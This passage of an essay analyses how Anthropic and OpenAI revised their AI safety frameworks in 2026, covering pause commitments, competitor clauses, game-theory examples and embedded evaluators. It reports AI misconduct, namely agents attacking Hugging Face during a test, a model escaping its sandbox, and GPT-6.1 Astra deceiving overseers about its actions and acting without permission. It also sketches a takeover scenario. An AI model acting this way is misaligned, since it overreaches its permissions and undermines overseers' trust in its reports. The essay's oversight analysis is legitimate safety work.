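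Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and a month later he began to argue for replacing it. He objected mainly that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds met. Declaring them met would have obliged Anthropic to protect the weights against attacks by states, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or cutting back so far that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either on its own, so staff assessing models were under pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the threshold.

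A simple formula shows how this pressure works. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, K the cost to the company of saying so, and R what the company would lose if it denied it and others later showed that it was wrong. A company that considers only its own interests declares the threshold met if

p × R > K

With invented values of R = 50 and K = 100, it never makes the declaration, even when it is certain. If K falls to 5, it makes the declaration once p passes 10%, even though the evidence about the model is the same.

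Version 3.0 lowers K. A developer could instead raise R by letting outsiders see the evidence, or give the decision to someone who doesn't bear K. But most of K was the cost of the safeguards, so a declaration that costs the company very little may also protect very few people. Karnofsky answers that the old safeguards would have protected nobody either, because no one was going to build them. He wants ambitious but achievable goals. He says one such goal, making the filters against weapons requests hard to defeat, got busy teams across the company to cooperate on something they would otherwise have neglected.

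Events since then only partly support the incentive argument. Anthropic would have had much more reason to resist declaring its research threshold met in November 2026 if doing so had still required ASL-4 security. But its public report in August had not shown how close it already was to the threshold, so dropping that requirement may have made the declaration easier without making the company especially open.

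GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. GovAI saw three options for Anthropic, which could keep its promise and pause, keep the promise but use an exception when the time came, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. GovAI preferred the last because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. It suggested modest commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

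GovAI sensibly prefers honesty to an empty promise, but honesty isn't a sufficient test. A company can make almost any promise unrealistic by failing to prepare for it, and then withdraw it in the name of honesty. Outsiders therefore have to ask whether keeping the promise was impossible or merely expensive. Anthropic illustrated the difficulty by citing RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, designed to stop the most capable states' highest-priority operations, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic's recommendations ask for roughly Level 4. RAND's judgement about Level 5 doesn't show that Level 4 is impossible, although it might still be too slow or costly for one company acting alone.

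### People who relied on the promise

Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments. But he argued that it had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another's commitments. In his view, a company with a strong reason to withdraw a promise still has to face consequences for doing so.

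Defenders of the change reply that the policy had always allowed for revision and contained an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act. Anthropic did not use this exception in 2026. It writes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while others press ahead, "has not yet arisen", which means it changed the promise in anticipation of the problem.

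Karnofsky decided against waiting because the old requirements were already distorting everyday decisions. He accepts that the policy led many people to believe that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One critic reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "tied the company to the mast", meaning that it would stop the company from giving in to temptation later.

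T. M. Scanlon's theory of promising, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), helps to show why this disagreement matters. Someone who carelessly leads another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to keep her from suffering a loss as a result, and a timely warning may be enough. But if he deliberately assures her, knowing that she wants the assurance, he must do what he said unless she releases him or he has a special justification.

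Suppose a researcher turned down another job in 2024 because she believed Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. If she drew that conclusion from loose talk, Anthropic owed her a correction, preferably before she accepted its offer. If its staff told her so in order to recruit her, Anthropic still has an obligation to her after announcing a new policy two years later, and it needs a justification good enough to give her in person. The shortage of specific examples of such reliance is relevant to how much harm the change did, but people had little reason to tell Anthropic why they made private career decisions.

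The argument continued through the year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among the reasons he no longer knew what kind of company Anthropic was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. The list is relevant to whether Anthropic takes the danger seriously, which Calvin also asked, but it does not address the complaint that the company went back on its word.

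### What a revisable promise still requires

Critics of the policy asked whether a company has promised anything if it can change the promise whenever it likes. Contract lawyers have a similar worry, and call a promise illusory if it leaves the person who made it free to do as she pleases. The employer Halliburton had kept the right to change or end its scheme for settling disputes with its staff. In 2002, the Supreme Court of Texas held that the company's promise was binding anyway, because it had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme and could not apply a change to a dispute it already knew about.

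Limits on how a developer can revise its safety framework would give a revisable promise some content, even though the framework is not usually a contract with the public. The developer has to follow the current version until it changes it, even while drafting a revision, and has to use the revision procedure it announced. It may not change a rule for a model that has already triggered it. Because it asked people to trust the rule on the basis of its purpose, it also has to explain any change to them in terms of that purpose.

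Anthropic's current procedure meets some of these requirements. The board must still approve each change after consulting the Trust, and the changelog records it. But Anthropic can publish the new version as late as the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The policy also has no rule about models already close to a threshold. Karnofsky objects to the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy at any time, because version 3.0 took him about a year of effort. That effort may well have discouraged careless changes, but outsiders could not see it or take part in it.

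A company can also pause without having promised to, and Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it remained free to do so. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic used the recent delay to its next model to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is evidence that Anthropic may still slow down after dropping the promise, but nobody could have planned on it, and Anthropic chose its terms. The same article reports that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, far longer than Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

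### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's 2026 changes went in the other direction. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a test task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced stricter isolation of its models and a monitoring system designed to flag worrying activity within 30 minutes. OpenAI also said it wanted to change its Preparedness Framework.

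Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company now handles models during research, internal use, and release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reason it gives is that the attack showed that isolating a highly capable model is not enough, so other protections have to work if the isolation fails.

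OpenAI was correcting its old arrangements, which had failed at their purpose. It has also held back a model. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would be sufficient, but thought it would be a great improvement on present practice if fully carried out.

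However, the November document describes OpenAI's practice but does not revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, which leaves open when it must. Unless OpenAI adds the ban on internet access to the framework and records later changes, it could relax the ban without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI's conduct has become stricter faster than its written commitments, which gives outsiders less basis for holding the company to its current practice next year.

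### A record of changed goals

Anthropic's roadmap is a useful model for recording revisions, although its goals are not binding. The company logs each change with its date and reason, and keeps the old wording in an archive called *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

| Goal | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" research projects on security | Completed by April, then replaced with more detailed goals |
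| Write an internal report on how keeping more data could improve safeguards | Completed by April |
| Set principles for keeping data | Removed in May, with an undated project in its place |
| Finish the first phase of the moonshot projects by 15 May | Postponed on 5 May to 30 September |
| Find ways round the weapons filters at least as well as all participants in the bug bounty, by 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

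The last goal shows why the old wording should stay available. A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. In February, Anthropic wrote that it had moderate confidence it could match bounty participants, and that it would judge the result by comparing their findings with its own. In October, it said it had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. Although Anthropic graded its own work, readers can check the result against the original goal.

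Ten days before the moonshot projects were due, Anthropic postponed them by four and a half months. It said it wanted to move the people and money to another goal, improving its security more broadly. In its policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it can't achieve it, and a change of priorities is a different reason. The explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic also said how far the projects had got by 5 May.

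The goal on data is a weaker case. Anthropic had promised to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that there would be none. In May it announced that it would not set one, and said that a major project was under way and that other internal pressures would keep it moving. Anthropic kept its promise, but outsiders no longer had a date by which to judge the work.

### Tests for a revision

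A developer can check a draft revision against five questions before it publishes it, and an outsider can use them afterwards.

Someone judging a revision should consider how close the old rule was to taking effect. Developers often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it, so a late change isn't proof of bad faith, but it should normally apply only to later models. Anthropic could have narrowed the ASL-3 security standard starting with the model after Opus 4, and either followed the old wording for Opus 4 or openly reported a breach.

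People who rely on a rule also need notice before it becomes weaker. Thirty days would give employees time to object and customers and governments time to respond. A developer should be able to add a protection immediately, so OpenAI was right to isolate its models first and explain later. The announcement should describe what the developer is removing as prominently as what it is adding. A summary that mentions only new reports and goals omits what matters to people who relied on the old promise.

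If a change to the criteria saves the developer money or time, people who don't share in the saving should have to approve it. Anthropic's procedure is a start, but it only requires the board to consult the Trust. A change that benefits the company can still be right. Excluding an irrelevant threat from a security standard, for example, saves money and harms nobody, and independent approval would help show that a particular exclusion is harmless.

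The developer also has to show that the new rule serves the old one's purpose, as the developer stated it at the time. Anthropic's earlier policy aimed to keep the risks from its own models acceptable. In version 3.0, the company says that the combined risk from all developers is what matters for society. This broader purpose may be better, but a company can justify nearly any change to a rule if it can also restate the rule's purpose. Anthropic would have been clearer if it had said that it was no longer unconditionally committed to the narrower aim, and then argued for the broader one.

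Finally, somebody outside the company should have had a chance to object while the text could still change. Karnofsky collected private comments on drafts of version 3.0, but the public first saw the policy on the day it took effect. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified two passages because readers had said they were unclear. If it had published a draft in January, those readers could have raised these points before the old policy lapsed, and people who had relied on the promise to pause could have argued for keeping that promise.

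## Keeping a commitment that competitors have not made

Anthropic's main published reason for dropping its promise to pause was that its competitors had not made the same promise. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, it says, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which each company responds sensibly to what the others are doing, yet all of them can end up worse off.

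### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to stop or continue. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, in invented units. The chance of one is 10% if both continue, 9% if one stops and 3% if both stop. A developer loses 3 if it stops alone, because customers move to its rival, and 1 if both stop. The table shows the expected result for one developer.

| | Rival goes on | Rival stops |
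|---|---|---|
| Go on | −10 | −9 |
| Stop | −9 − 3 = −12 | −3 − 1 = −4 |

A developer does better by going on if its rival goes on (−10 against −12) and by stopping if its rival stops (−4 against −9). Each developer would like to stop, provided the other does too.

A developer doesn't need to be certain of its rival, though. If s is the probability that the rival stops, stopping has the better expected result when

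−12 + 8s > −10 + s

so s has to be above 2/7, or about 29%. A developer could reasonably stop even if it thought its rival would probably go on.

If one developer's stopping cut the chance of catastrophe to 6% instead of 9%, stopping alone would give −6 − 3 = −9. That is better than the −10 from continuing, so a developer should stop whatever its rival does. With these figures, stopping alone is worse than continuing only if the chance stays above 7%, meaning that one developer's restraint lowers the total risk by less than three percentage points. Anthropic says that a lone pause could even raise the risk. If the chance rose to 11%, stopping alone would give −14, and a developer would need to be about 36% sure that its rival would stop too before stopping itself.

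The example assumes that each developer cares about the whole loss of 100. A company that counted only 15 of it, because most of the victims would be other people, would continue even if its rival stopped (−1.35 for continuing against −1.45 for stopping), so it couldn't honestly blame its rival for that decision.

A company might also dislike a pause that everyone joined. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. In the example, if lost benefits raised the penalty for a joint stop from 1 to 8, stopping together would give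 −11, which is worse than going on together. Any developer that cites its competitors as the reason for going on should answer the same question, as Karnofsky did when he favoured a global pause.

### How much one developer can change

Anthropic held back alone with the first Claude. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training the model in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but it earned the company a reputation for putting safety first. Amodei told TIME he suspected the decision was right, though "not totally clear-cut".

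This supports the argument against stopping alone, but Anthropic was then a startup of about 50 people, and its competitors weren't learning from its products. Restraint by a leading company may have a larger effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already shown to work, so they need less computing power. If American companies delayed each release by another six months, Chinese companies would start learning from each model about six months later, so the gap might hardly change.

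That estimate covers the whole American industry. If Anthropic alone slowed down, Chinese developers could follow OpenAI instead. Delaying releases also doesn't reduce the danger from models a company is already using internally. If one of several companies with similar models stopped alone, I expect the direct effect would be closer to the one point in the first version of the example than to the four points in the other. A lone developer's best chance of lowering the risk significantly is to change what its competitors do.

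Asking competitors to slow down has not been enough. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a Nikkei count of 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026, and finds that the main American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 that month. These counts are a poor measure of how fast the models' abilities are growing, but they give no sign that any company was waiting for the others.

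### When a promise becomes expensive

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a general problem with promises about the future. A government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it says it will not build dams to protect houses there. But once the houses exist, the government is better off building the dams, and people who expect this will build the houses. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when announced but stops being the best when the government has to carry it out.

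A promise to pause can fail in the same way. In the version of the example where stopping alone cuts the risk to 6%, the developer keeps its promise as long as it would lose only 3 by stopping, because stopping gives −9 and continuing gives −10. A few years later it has more customers and investors, and would lose 5 by stopping. Stopping now gives −11, so the developer continues, even though the danger is the same and it may have been sincere when it promised.

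In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom to change their minds. He imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. If the victim has a secret crime of his own, he can confess it to the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. A developer can likewise give itself a reason to keep its word, for instance by depositing money that it would forfeit if it broke it. In the example, a penalty of 2 would be enough, because the developer would then get −12 from going on and −11 from stopping.

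A binding promise can also change what the rival does. In the first version of the example, if one developer has visibly made itself unable to continue, its rival gets −9 by continuing and −4 by stopping, so it stops. Anthropic's argument treats competitors' choices as fixed, whereas Schelling's point was that a commitment can change them. But the rival has to see the commitment, believe it, and fear the catastrophe about as much as the committed developer does. A rival that counted only 15 of the 100 lost in a catastrophe would continue and take the customers.

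In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used Homer's Ulysses as his model of binding oneself in advance. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begged to be released. He knew beforehand what would tempt him, what he had to avoid doing, and when the crew could safely untie him. A developer with an unfinished framework knows roughly what will tempt it, but not yet what it will have to refuse.

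If a developer fixes the details of its commitment too early, it may bind itself to the wrong thing. Anthropic came to think it had done this when it promised protection against theft by states. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster pointed out that a constitution strict enough to restrain politicians can also prevent them from dealing with an emergency. But if the developer leaves the details open, people who are already tempted to weaken the commitment will decide how strict it should be. It is safer to settle early who will decide, and to choose people with no shares or bonuses that depend on the next release.

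Ulysses could also tell his crew to ignore everything he said until they had passed the island. A developer can't dismiss all its later reasons for changing its commitment, because some will be based on new discoveries. It can ask whether a reason would still matter if it had no competitors. Evidence that a threshold is in the wrong place would still matter, but news that a rival is about to release a better model would not. Anthropic would reply that competitors' conduct affects the total risk. If so, a developer should write down beforehand which conduct would change its obligations, and how.

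### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to do this. Anthropic put three such clauses in an appendix to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI put one in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Clause | What the developer must establish first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a clear lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | It delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
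| Anthropic: careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | It matches or exceeds their protection, and delays if it has to |
| Anthropic: a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
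| OpenAI: a careless competitor | Rigorous confirmation that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer |

OpenAI is obliged to keep its safeguards, though a careless competitor can weaken that obligation. Anthropic is obliged to delay only if it is far ahead or its competitors are careful. The difference matters most when a company can't tell what its competitors are doing, as is usually the case. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, while Anthropic need not delay. Under a precautionary designation, by contrast, uncertainty is a reason to apply safeguards.

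Anthropic's clauses also don't apply to the situation that its argument is about. If one close competitor is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. If it used its competitors to justify continuing, it would still have to compare its models and safeguards with theirs in the risk report.

If every developer adopted Anthropic's clause on careful competitors, each could wait for strong evidence that all the others were careful. They could all keep developing AI indefinitely without breaking a promise, like two people who each offer to put down their weapon after the other does.

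The clause on a clear lead is easy to avoid. Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant, so it can always say that its lead is still too small. It also judges for itself how close its competitors are, and a company that didn't want to delay would have a reason to overestimate them. The debate about China is vague in the same way. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. She asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead how large it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure, a government can also keep saying that its lead is too small.

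OpenAI's clause is open to a different abuse. OpenAI itself judges whether the other developer's safeguards are comparable and whether lowering its own would raise the overall risk. If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could stay ahead of it with very weak ones. Several companies with this clause could also lower their safeguards in turn, each citing the last one to do so. The duty to announce the change is the best protection against this, since outsiders could at least dispute the reasons. I think OpenAI's clause is still the better design, because a company that isn't sure about its competitors has to keep its safeguards.

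### What Amodei proposed, and what Anthropic did

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about how advanced ones might go wrong. By 2026, he believed another year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

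In that essay, he committed Anthropic to adopting only one of his proposals without waiting for other developers, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also wanted governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. So in September he still treated slowing down as something for developers to do together.

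By the time its CEO published his essay on 30 November, Anthropic had slowed down on its own. It had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

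Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had caused "costly delays". But Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months, so customers were getting better products.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and about 12% to 23% of a six- to 12-month lead over a Chinese one. The loss would be smaller if the companies behind slowed down too.

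The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Still, the rise is evidence that a delay doesn't always ruin a listed company.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is a much smaller step, and it exempts safety and security work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested such waits in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the low end of the range Amodei wants the law to require, delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and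 it is only slightly worse. These figures depend on one speculative model, but even 126 days is only about a third of the extra year Amodei hoped for.

### Whether a criterion or a choice caused the delays

If safety frameworks constrain developers, some release delays should follow from written criteria. The clearest case is a short delay in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, describes how members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing releases, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He still postponed the release for tests, a decision he called painful. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay lasted only until the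 team could answer a specific question set by the RSP.

OpenAI's measures of August 2026 had more than one cause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links them to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that threshold, which gave the company a reason to stop internal work on Astra that lacked those safeguards.

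But OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. I know of no criterion that determined the length of the two-week pause. Sam Altman referred to a general commitment to intervene when abilities outpace safety. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security.

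Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September Altman discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, but only because Astra was using so much computing power, not as a safety measure. OpenAI later halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in response to the model's unauthorised behaviour rather than a capability threshold.

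Anthropic's six-week delay seems to have been voluntary. According to Tech Trenches, the company disclosed in its 26 October filing that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. It did not announce that it had met its research threshold until 10 November, so that announcement can't have triggered the delay, and meeting the threshold wouldn't have required one anyway. The framework may still have influenced the decision, because the company already planned to strengthen security for the weights, but Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long.

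Defenders of version 3.0 can fairly say that Anthropic waited longer when it had made no promise than it is known to have waited under one. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. With a written criterion, it would at least know what evidence to look for.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record, and public pressure to slow down was strong. None of this shows what the company would do if it were short of money and a competitor had just overtaken it, which is when people would most need the promise.

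### Slowing down in small steps

A developer has options between stopping completely and going on. Schelling noted that two parties who don't trust each other enough for one large exchange can divide it into small ones, so that neither risks much at any point.

Suppose one developer in the first version of the two-developer example stops for a tenth of the time, giving up a tenth as much and affecting the risk a tenth as much. If its rival ignores the pause, the developer loses 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the rival responds by stopping and both then stay stopped, the developer gains nearly 6, the difference between −10 and −4. The short pause is worthwhile if the chance of that response is above about 3%, compared with the 29% needed to justify stopping outright. Real pauses may not scale in proportion, but a developer clearly needs much less trust in its rival to try a short one.

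Competitors sometimes respond. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access for embedded evaluators, although thezvi complains that neither company has given them the full access of an employee. Amodei says that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. The day his second essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

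A short pause can reassure a competitor only if the competitor can tell that it happened. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic has also not said that anyone checks the 14-day wait. It could ask an outside evaluator to confirm the date training starts and to inspect a log of every job that used the new model during the 14 days.

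## What outside reviewers and the law can hold a developer to

Outsiders can check much of a developer's conduct while its standard still has gaps. For example, an evaluator can confirm when training began without knowing how much risk is acceptable.

Outside reviewers can check whether the people named in the framework made the decision on time and with the required reports. They can check the developer's candour by comparing what it published with the evidence it held, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. They can also check whether the developer interprets its framework consistently. If it applied safeguards after one ambiguous biology result, it needs a reason not to apply them after a similar one.

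American courts review government agencies in much the same way. In 1981, the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because most carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Court did this without deciding how safe a car had to be. Similarly, if a developer drops a threshold because it has no good test, a reviewer could ask why it didn't look for a better one.

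But a company can follow its procedures, publish its evidence and consistently apply a threshold that is far too high. A reviewer has to assess the risk itself to catch that.

### External review under Anthropic's policy

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Separately, external reviewers may comment on the substance of a risk report, including its reasoning and the overall level of risk.

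Anthropic must arrange this second kind of review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if the report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable, and in its November determination it did not decide this for its existing models. The rule covers only risk reports, so neither the prospectus containing that determination nor the Mythos 5.2 system card needed external review.

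Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust has to approve them. Reviewers must have experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and of how such tests can give misleading results. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Family members, partners and housemates of Anthropic staff can't take part.

Reviewers see far more of the report than the public does. Anthropic may cut material from the public version for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, safety or privacy, but it may cut the reviewers' copy only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. Reviewers can publish criticism of the report and of the company's conduct. They can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size, but if they disagree with the report, they have to say whether the hidden material matters to the disagreement, so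 readers at least learn when an expert has reasons they aren't allowed to see.

The timing is the weakest part of the arrangement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do before the board and the Trust receive it. Reviewers get it within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, so a critical review may well arrive after the decision it criticises. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board's review, and may later require this. METR's review of the research section of the August report came out 83 days after the report, by which time Anthropic had filed its first public registration statement.

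### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could see a decision while the company is still making it. In September 2026, Amodei promised them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. That tie would probably disqualify Accenture from reviewing a risk report, but the embedded programme is separate. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

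Anthropic has also given employee-level access to six researchers from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the access but objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says large banks, by contrast, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. The access programme is separate from METR's eleven-week study of research speed, which began well before it, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat.

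OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with pre-approved interviewees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
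| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that the company can in many cases approve each member of the assessor's team (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors good choices but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and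 commitments. That is the most useful thing an insider could check in an unfinished framework, because it doesn't depend on settling the missing criteria.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. This is not the employee-like access Altman promised, though it may be a fair description of a pilot.

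Some of Apollo's terms are worth copying. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the pilot.

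Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, though OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, a developer that wants credible evaluation should tell its staff in writing what they may say to evaluators.

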